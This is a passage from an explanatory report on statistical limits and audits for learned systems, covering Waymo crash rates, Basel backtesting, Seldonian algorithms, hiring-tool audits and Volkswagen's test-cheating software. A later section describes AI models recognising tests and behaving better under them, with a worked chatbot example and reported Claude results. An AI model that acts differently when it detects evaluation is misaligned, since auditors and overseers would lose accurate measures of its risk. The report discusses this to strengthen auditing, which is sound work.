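In the last row, the fleet has an 80% chance of passing. A smaller improvement is harder to detect, so a fleet that reduced deaths by only 5% would need 215 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover even the 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

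Waymo, which has the largest American fleet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just under the lowest of the figures for deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

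For less severe crashes the evidence is much stronger:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Although 3 is a small count, a fleet whose true average was 8 or more would have 3 or fewer crashes less than 5% of the time, so chance cannot explain the gap.

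The human benchmark is a larger source of doubt, because drivers do not report every crash. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police and raises the human injury rate to match. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% below it. Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes.

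IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by an American road-safety institute, supports the general result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco the reduction in all police-reportable crashes was only 35%, whereas Waymo's own figure for injury crashes there is 90%. These two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different crashes and years, but if a regulator set a limit on "the crash rate" without defining it, companies could choose the more favorable figure.

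The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company. US rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list objects, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody builds such a car without taking precautions, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence engineers already had. For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's fatality rate is a tenth of the human rate, and think that otherwise it is double the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be almost 99% sure. That is far fewer miles than 275 million, but the result depends on the initial 90%, which came from the people who built the car. A regulator that accepted this reasoning would have to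 examine the engineering evidence behind the 90% as closely as the mileage.

### How bank supervisors test risk models

Banking rules include a statistical limit with penalties. Large banks use models to estimate how much they might lose by trading. One such estimate is value at risk, which, in the version supervisors test, is the loss a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a bigger loss is called an exception. A correct model produces 2.5 exceptions on average over 250 trading days, or about a year.

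The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, ties the count to the capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* gives these zones:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70, rising to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00, or the supervisor may forbid the model |

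According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a correct model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone by producing five or more exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the model's estimate. If losses exceed the estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. If they exceed it on 3% of days, the chance is 12.8%.

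Moving the boundary would reduce one error and increase the other. If supervisors rejected models at seven exceptions instead of five, they would wrongly reject just 1.4% of correct models but accept 37.5% of those that fail on 3% of days. The Committee therefore chose three zones instead of a single cut-off. In the amber zone, where the evidence is ambiguous, the bank must hold somewhat more capital and can explain the exceptions. A correct model reaches the red zone only about 3 times in 10,000, so the supervisor can act there with little risk of treating the bank unfairly.

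The amber multipliers are meant to correct the model's error as well as penalise it. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model fails on 2% of days. If losses followed a bell curve, raising the model's estimates by about 13% would bring the failure rate down to 1%, and 1.5 × 1.13 is about 1.70. The Committee also took into account that real trading losses are extreme more often than a bell curve predicts.

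Under another Basel rule, a day counts as an exception if the bank cannot produce its loss or its model's estimate for that day. A similar rule would be worth copying for learned systems, because without it an AI company could improve its record by losing its logs.

Not every country applies these multipliers yet. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) reports that Canada and Japan have adopted the new market-risk rules, while the EU will apply them from January 2027 and Britain will apply the part on banks' own models from 2028. US regulators proposed their version again in March 2026 without a starting date. An older US rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *VaR-based measure* (2014), applies a multiplier of 3.00 to 4.00 to a different measure of risk. Under both the new rules and the older US rule, moving from green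 to red raises a bank's multiplier by a third.

The EU has also suspended the consequences of failing a companion test, which checks whether a bank's risk model tracks the profits and losses on its books. Trading desks were failing it even when their models might not have been at fault, so the test will serve only for monitoring until the end of 2029. Regulators may soon drop the penalty for failing a test if too many sound models fail it.

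A regulator could use the same zones for the hospital tool that may miss at most 5% of strokes. In a hospital with 200 strokes a year, a tool exactly at the limit would miss 10 on average, and the amber zone would start at 15 under the Basel formula. A tool with a true miss rate of 6% would reach 15 misses in only about 22% of years. One hospital has too few stroke cases to reveal such a small decline, so the manufacturer would have to pool results from many hospitals.

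### Algorithms that can decline to give an answer

The Basel test checks a model that a bank already uses. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019 to build the check into the learning itself. They called their methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user states a limit and a tolerated chance of error, *δ*, and the algorithm must satisfy

Pr(the policy it returns meets the limit) ≥ 1 − *δ*

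The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the data at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy that earns a high reward and seems likely to pass.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm that is correct with probability 1 − *δ*.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The data used to choose a policy have to be separate from the data used to test it, because a policy chosen for its good results was usually lucky to some degree. Suppose a developer tests 100 controllers on 1,000 glucose readings each, and every controller has a true low-glucose rate of 1%. The best controller will typically show only about three low readings, or 0.3%. On fresh data, its rate would return to about 1%.

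Thomas and colleagues used the method to predict the grades of about 43,000 students at a Brazilian university from entrance-exam scores. Standard methods tended to predict men's grades too high and women's too low, while the Seldonian versions kept the difference between the sexes within a limit the researchers had set. They also used the method to adjust a formula for mealtime insulin doses in a simulated patient, and required 95% confidence that the change would not increase low glucose. An ordinary learning method often made low glucose more common. The Seldonian one kept the old doses until it had enough data to support a change.

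Researchers have since extended the idea to other systems. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies it to agents that have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, where the limit might be on the expected number of collisions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to language models. Its bound comes from a *t*-test, which needs enough data for the average harm score to follow a bell curve. That can take a lot of data if harm is rare but severe. *SMC-ES* (2026) also covers performance. It guarantees, with confidence 1 − *δ*, that the chance of meeting a scenario in which the policy breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated reward is at most *ε*. If the scenarios come from a simulator, the guarantee applies only to scenarios as the simulator generates them.

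This framework counts "No Solution Found" as safe, but that result is safe only if the system has something safe to fall back on. For example, a patient can stay on the old insulin doses if those were acceptable. An algorithm that never returned a policy would also satisfy the guarantee, so a regulator should check how often an algorithm returns one.

### The price of a guarantee

How much data step 3 needs depends on the formula for the upper bound. One of the most general is Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of any independent measurements between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

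true rate ≤ observed rate + √(ln(1 ÷ *δ*) ÷ 2*n*)

Suppose the limit is 1% and the observed rate is 0.5%. To certify the policy with 95% confidence, the square root can be at most 0.005, which takes

*n* = ln(20) ÷ (2 × 0.005<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 60,000 samples

Testing requires far fewer samples when each outcome is classified only as harmful or not. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound on the harm rate of just under 1% from 6 harmful outcomes in 1,200. Hoeffding's formula requires 50 times as much data because it allows for measurements that vary far more than rare yes-or-no events do. A regulator that prescribed the wrong formula could make it impractical to show that a reasonable limit is met.

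The formula requires independent samples. Glucose sensors would collect 60,000 readings from 15 patients in 14 days, but readings from the same patient resemble each other, and 15 patients cannot represent everyone who will wear the pump. For a limit meant to protect patients in general, each patient should count as one sample, however many readings they supply.

### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

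A developer often has a finished system with an adjustable setting, such as how strict a classifier is, and wants to know where to put it. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives a simple rule. The developer collects *n* past cases and calculates the average loss at each setting *λ*. The loss can be at most *B*, and it must never rise as *λ* becomes stricter. The developer then picks the least strict *λ* for which

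(*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)) × average loss(*λ*) + *B* ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The expected loss on the next case is then at most *α*. The second term on the left accounts for this unseen case by giving it the largest possible loss.

Suppose a developer has 999 harmful requests and wants the classifier to miss at most 1% of them. The loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so *B* is 1. The rule becomes

(misses + 1) ÷ 1,000 ≤ 0.01

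and the developer chooses the least strict setting with no more than 9 misses.

This guarantee is weaker than the Seldonian one because it holds only on average over the sets of 999 requests the developer might have collected. An unlucky set could lead to a setting that misses more than 1%. With nine misses in 999 trials, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.6%, which is above 1%. A regulator that wants confidence in the particular classifier on sale would do better to require a Seldonian guarantee.

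The rule also requires the developer to know what would have happened at every setting. This is easy for a classifier, because the tester can run the same request again, but much harder for an insulin pump, because nobody can go back and give a patient a different dose. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a version for policies that act. It rejects some of a policy's proposed actions to control the expected risk, so it can make an unsafe policy usable. A Seldonian algorithm certifies the policy it has chosen but cannot regulate one that somebody else has trained.

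### Tests that allow any number of looks

The calculations so far assume that the tester fixes the sample size in advance. Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of error, so vaccine surveillance and drug trials plan for repeated checks. Anytime-valid tests allow the tester to check after every case and stop at any point.

One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. The tester starts with a score of 1 and bets against the claim that the harm rate is 1% or more. If the tester suspects that the real rate is 0.5%, the score changes as follows:

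- After a harmless outcome, multiply it by 0.995 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.005.
- After a harmful outcome, multiply it by 0.005 ÷ 0.01, or 0.5.

If the harm rate is exactly 1%, the score stays about the same on average, because 0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 1. At a higher rate, it tends to fall. Jean Ville published a theorem in 1939 showing that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore certify the system as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of passing a system that breaks the limit.

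With no harmful outcomes, the score reaches 20 after 595 cases, about twice as many as the rule of three requires. Each harmful outcome adds about 140 cases to that total. A system with a true rate of harmful outcomes of 0.5% would typically need about 1,900 cases.

The same method works in reverse once a product is in use. The monitor bets that the rate has risen above 1%, doubling the score after each harmful outcome and reducing it by about 1% after each harmless one. If the rate is 2% from the start of monitoring, the score typically reaches 20 after about 770 cases. If the rate stays within the limit, the chance of a false alarm over the product's life is at most 5%, however often the regulator checks the score.

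Each method depends on assumptions about the data:

| Method | What it promises | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | A bound on the rate, with 95% confidence | Independent trials at the same rate, and a number of trials fixed in advance |
| Basel zones | Known rates of wrongly rejecting and accepting a model | Exceptions on different days are independent, though a market crash can cause several in a week |
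| Seldonian algorithm | A chance of at most *δ* of returning a policy that breaks the limit | The test data come from the same conditions as use, and the fallback is safe |
| Conformal risk control | An expected loss of at most *α* on the next case | The next case could equally well have been one of the past ones |
| Anytime-valid test | At most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wrong verdict | Every case counts, and the tester sets each bet before seeing the outcome |

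### When the patients change

Distribution shift can break any of these guarantees, as it did for the learned controllers in the diabetes simulator.

A limit can fail even when the policy and every individual patient's risk stay the same. Suppose an insulin controller leaves adults below 54 mg/dL for 0.5% of the time and children for 3%. In a trial where 5% of the patients are children, the average is

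0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 3% = 0.625%

which is comfortably within a limit of 1%. If 30% of the people who buy the pump are children, the average is 1.25%.

The manufacturer could correct for this by giving the children's results more weight, if it knew the future mix of patients. But a trial of 1,200 people would include only 60 children. Even if none of them had a severe low, the children's true rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three. Separate limits for adults and children would be safer than a weighted average, and they would force the manufacturer to recruit more children.

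Nobody can list every relevant group in advance, so researchers have also built monitors that look for shift while a system is in use. One kind ranks how unusual each new input is compared with earlier ones. The ranks are evenly spread if nothing has changed, but if unusual inputs become more common, a betting score like the one above rises and eventually sets off an alarm. In 2025 Drew Prinster and colleagues proposed a monitor called WATCH, which adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when a change is too severe to adapt to. This helps because people soon ignore alarms from a monitor that reacts to every new kind of patient.

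A change in the inputs may be harmless, and harm can increase even when the inputs look normal. For example, a new brand of insulin could act faster without making the first glucose readings look unusual. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas therefore proposed in 2021 monitoring the error rate itself and raising an alarm only when it has risen by more than a chosen amount. This suits an insulin pump, whose sensor shows the result within hours. It would not help much with a hiring tool, because the employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have done.

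Monitors can limit how long a violation lasts, but they cannot extend a guarantee to conditions that nobody has tested.

### When the system changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases, and says that dividing the miles among them would leave too little data for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole programme, but not for checking a new release.

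Suppose one release drives 10 million miles before another replaces it. At the human benchmark rate, it would have about 2.1 crashes with serious injuries. A release as dangerous as the average human driver would still have a 12% chance of having none, so the absence of such crashes would not rule out that level of danger. Ordinary injury crashes are more common, so a difference would show up sooner. Over the same distance, the human benchmark predicts about 38 of them, while Waymo's usual rate predicts about 7. A regulator could use them to check each release if it assumes that a release with few minor injuries will also have few serious ones. Waymo relies on its own tests before each release and uses the road data afterwards to check whether those tests were sound.

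For single decisions, such as reading a brain scan, a developer can carry over some of the old evidence. If the new version gives a different answer on only a small share of strokes, its miss rate cannot have risen by more than that share:

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + share of strokes with a different answer

If the old tool missed 4% of strokes and the new one disagrees with it on 0.5% of strokes, the new one misses at most 4.5%. The tester can find the disagreements by running both versions on stored scans, and doctors then need to review only those. A regulator could write this check into an approved plan for changing an AI device. It works less well for driving, where one different decision changes every situation that follows.

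### When the harm is too rare to count

Confirming aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Bank supervisors face a similar difficulty with default risk, the risk that the companies and governments whose bonds a bank holds will fail to pay. Banks must model a loss so large that it should occur in only one year in a thousand. The Basel Committee accepts that standard backtesting cannot validate such a model. It tells banks to rely more on indirect methods, such as stress tests and scenarios, and not to limit these to events that have already happened.

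Driverless-car companies do the same with simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it cannot reveal a kind of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

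Misuse of a general-purpose model is harder to test than either. If the limit allows safeguards to fail against at most 1 attacker in 1,000, the rule of three requires 3,000 independent attempts without a success. If the testers all know the same tricks, a regulator may learn little more from 3,000 attempts than from 30. The regulator would learn more by hiring several teams with different skills and paying them for each success. The result would still apply only to those teams and the time they had, and would not justify a failure rate for all future attackers.

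### When the developer chooses the tests

Even with perfect data, a developer can obtain a false pass by running many tests and submitting the best. If a system breaks the limit and each test has a 5% chance of passing it anyway, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests passes is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64%

If a developer keeps adjusting a system against the same test set, the system gradually fits those cases, and its score stops predicting how it will do on others. A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently during it, and a larger sample will not correct this.

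Correcting for 20 tests only doubles the number of trials each test needs. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%, the regulator can demand 99.75% confidence from each test. The rule of three then becomes a rule of six, because ln(400) is about 6, and showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. The regulator can make this correction only if it knows how many tests the developer ran.

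## What an auditor must be able to see

A regulator can correct for a developer's 19 unsubmitted tests only if it knows about them, and the developer has little reason to disclose them. An outside auditor therefore has to examine the developer's records.

Besides statistics, an auditor needs to know which version of the system is in use, and needs logs that the operator cannot secretly alter and tests that the operator did not choose. The auditor's income should not depend on a favourable result, and somebody must have the power to act if the audit finds problems.

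### Outcomes, systems and procedures

An audit can examine what a system has done, how it behaves under test, or how its operator manages it. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the choice looks like this:

| What the auditor examines | In a hiring audit | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The share of men and of women the tool selected | The cause of a gap, and harm to groups whose details nobody recorded |
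| The system | How the tool scores applications the auditor supplies | How employers use the scores, and applicants unlike those in the test |
| The operator's procedures | Who approves updates and who handles complaints | A faulty tool at a company that follows its procedures |

Knight Capital's review of its trading controls, which overlooked the risk of a faulty router, was mostly an audit of procedures.

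It helps auditors to combine the approaches. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks of governance and risk assessment to the comparison of selection rates. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of companies developing the most capable general-purpose models should examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models, because a model can cause harm before the company releases it.

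### Records that nobody can quietly change

An auditor can check the version of a policy with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single number in the file almost certainly changes the hash. If a manufacturer submits the hash of its approved insulin policy, an auditor can compute the hash of the policy on any pump and compare the two.

Hashes can also protect logs. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute every later hash. If the company sends its latest hash to the regulator each day, the recomputed hashes will not match the ones the regulator holds.

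This does not show that an entry was true when the company wrote it, or that the company recorded everything. An operator can also hand over only part of the evidence, as the robotaxi company Cruise did after a crash in 2023. When a model runs on the company's own servers, an outsider cannot easily tell which model is answering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify and control AI models in use. Commercial building blocks exist for 15 of them, but the ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates.

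Auditors of hiring tools often have to reconstruct each applicant's score from logs after the decision. *Pramana* (2026) proposes that the tool record what it claims about each applicant, and the source of each claim, at the moment it decides. A rejected applicant could use the same record to contest the decision.

### The four-fifths rule

American employers have a long-standing rule of thumb for outcomes. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate is generally evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. Suppose a tool advances 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The impact ratio is

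30% ÷ 45% = 0.67

which is below 0.8. This does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the tool measures something the job requires. As with a high reporting ratio for a drug, the next step is to investigate.

The ratio of selection rates can hide a large difference in rejection rates. If a tool advances 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, above the four-fifths threshold, although the tool rejects women five times as often. A small group can also fall below the threshold by chance. If every applicant has a 40% chance of selection, a group of 20 will have a selection rate below 32%, four-fifths of that chance, about a quarter of the time.

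### New York's audit law

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law dates from 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

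The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the top 20 scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20 people, no woman gets an interview.

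The required audit does not cover age. In 2023 the company iTutorGroup settled a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants, and an audit limited to sex and race could have missed those rejections.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found published audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

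The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law by posting no audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Some employers may have had no covered tool, and others may have audited one and kept the result private, but an outsider could not tell these cases apart.

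The audits that did appear were often hard to interpret. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 of them. About 16% of the reports used test data in place of real applicants, and some of that data consisted of scores from a random-number function, which can't show how the tool treats anyone. Auditors could also pool data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit that included few or none of its own decisions.

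Some companies overwrote each year's report by posting the next one at the same web address. Without the tool's version number, even a reader who had both reports could not tell whether a better ratio came from a better tool.

Another problem was that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 45 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.89, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 in 150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.59. Using this worst case, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure was 28%.

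### Why the ratio did not bind anyone

More than half of the 116 audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Local Law 144 did not require any of those employers to change anything, because it sets no minimum ratio. It requires employers to publish their ratios, whether high or low, so an employer with a ratio of 0.67 could comply by publishing it.

The city hoped that applicants would avoid unfair tools and that employers would therefore buy better ones. But applicants rarely saw an audit, and people who need a job can seldom turn one down because of the software used in hiring. Employers with poor audit results also had a reason not to publish them, because a discrimination case can cost far more than the penalty, which is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum at $547,500 a year by counting a missing audit as one violation a day, although the law does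 not say how to count violations.

The chance of detection was low too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations in the same material. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, whose own firm performs company audits of this kind, list incomplete documentation among the city's other failings.

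The city promised better training and complaint handling, and said it would ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. By November 2026 the department had more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect tougher investigations and noted that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas. Local Law 144 itself gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, according to *Null Compliance*, so it is unclear how far the commissioner could use subpoenas in hiring cases.

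In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The federal employment commission then moved to withdraw them. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) still advise employers to check for adverse impact.

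A city that wanted a binding limit would have to choose its own number and defend it. Automatically banning tools with a ratio below 0.8 would be too crude, because small groups can easily fall below that by chance. A better rule would require every employer that uses software to rank applicants to file a declaration, so that the city could check who had claimed to be exempt. If a ratio fell below 0.8 by more than chance could explain, the employer would have 60 days to show that the tool measured something the job required, or stop using it.

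### Volkswagen's diesel software

Even a numerical limit backed by a test and heavy penalties can fail if the operator knows what the test looks like. US rules limited Volkswagen's diesel cars to about 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Testers ran each car on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's software used signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position to recognise the sequence. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road.

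In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that expected the American cars to be clean and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in the California air regulator's laboratory.

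The road measurements alone did not settle the matter. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that the update had done little. US regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. This threatened future sales, so the company could not wait for the regulators to prove their case, and in September 2015 it admitted that it had cheated.

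About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back cars, compensating owners and reducing pollution. The next year it agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and one manager received a seven-year prison sentence. Even so, the cheating had lasted more than six years, probably because the people responsible thought nobody would measure the cars outside a laboratory.

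Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have also had to pass a test on ordinary roads. Regulators at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, because traffic, hills and weather vary and portable instruments are less accurate. A limit tested in real use may therefore need to be looser than one tested in a laboratory, but it is harder to cheat.

### When the system can recognise a test

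Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, so an inspector with the code could in principle have found the deception. A learned system might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and nobody could find the difference by reading the learned policy. Some current AI models can recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that when it replayed one of its scenarios, the output of newer Claude models identified it as a test more often than that of older ones.

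Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 2% of harmful requests in ordinary use, but to only 0.1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the auditor will measure

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

or about a seventh of the true rate, however many tests of this kind the auditor runs.

The obvious remedy is to measure real use, as in the car study. An insulin pump's sensor records the patient's glucose whether or not the pump is being inspected. For a chatbot, an auditor could draw a random sample of real conversations and have people judge the answers.

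An auditor could also run unannounced checks. For example, it could send an employer pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, through the same web page that everyone uses, and compare the responses. This tests the whole hiring process, including the recruiter, though it wastes some of the recruiter's time. An auditor could test a chatbot in the same way, using accounts that look ordinary, since a developer that can identify the auditor's accounts could treat them differently.

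Neither remedy suits harms that are very rare or catastrophic. Auditors will still have to stage tests for these, because nobody should wait for ordinary use to reveal whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. They should report how often the model appeared to suspect it was being tested. With access to the model's internal workings, they can also try to suppress that suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some tests the model behaved worse.

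Keeping test questions secret helps with a different problem, developers training for the test, but it may not always work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated the market for AI evaluations and found that withholding the questions narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may fear losing the client if they report bad news. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories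 reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. A regulator could still adopt all the changes together by charging AI developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still hires them. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, and they found no published audit in which it failed a tool. Employers may not have published the failures, which is another reason to have auditors send every result to the regulator.

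Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Objections to deep access

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A model's weights and training methods are trade secrets, and every extra person or computer with access gives thieves another target. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. A few members of an audit team could inspect the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, under a confidentiality agreement, without taking copies.

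Many audits need less access than developers fear. Calculating an impact ratio requires the tool's decisions and the applicants' demographic details, but not the model's weights. Finding out why the ratio is low may require much more, and for that purpose Local Law 144 put the audit duty on the wrong company, the employer. Most employers rent their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's model or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves open how auditors should obtain access and what evidence they should collect.

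Privacy is a harder problem, because chatbot logs can contain medical histories and confessions, and a hiring auditor needs to know applicants' race, which many prefer not to state. Collecting only totals, as the vaccine researchers did from health plans, would keep most of this information private, but someone would still have to read a sample of the original records. Users should at least know that someone may read theirs.

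A small company may also struggle to pay for a deep audit. If 100 employers rent the same tool, they could share one thorough audit of the vendor and each calculate only their own ratios. For general-purpose AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the depth of the audit to the risk. They define four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice. The second, which they recommend for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company tells them. Only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the developer, and they say nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

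Developers have accepted some outside scrutiny. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. OpenAI also let METR, a non-profit evaluator, read GPT-5's reasoning and gave it information about the model's training. However, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report. The same year, evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for their work, which cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

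OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code commits them to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Most such access still depended on private contracts in early 2026. Brundage and colleagues report that the terms are rarely public and that developers can strongly influence what evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish. The European Commission has a stronger position under the EU's AI Act, which lets it demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

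## Reporting duties for self-driving vehicles and AI medical devices

US law already requires companies to report harm from two kinds of learned system. Companies that make or run self-driving vehicles report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Manufacturers of AI medical devices report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. NHTSA has set no numerical limit on how often a driving policy may fail, so its record shows what reporting can achieve without such a limit.

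### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA created the reporting duty in 2021 with a Standing General Order, which binds only the companies it names. By May 2026, the order named 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Some make or run automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions. Others make driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person watches the road.

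A company must report a crash on a public road if its driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. NHTSA chose that window to allow for the handover between software and driver. Otherwise, a company could leave out any crash in which the software switched off a second before the collision.

| Event | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
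| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
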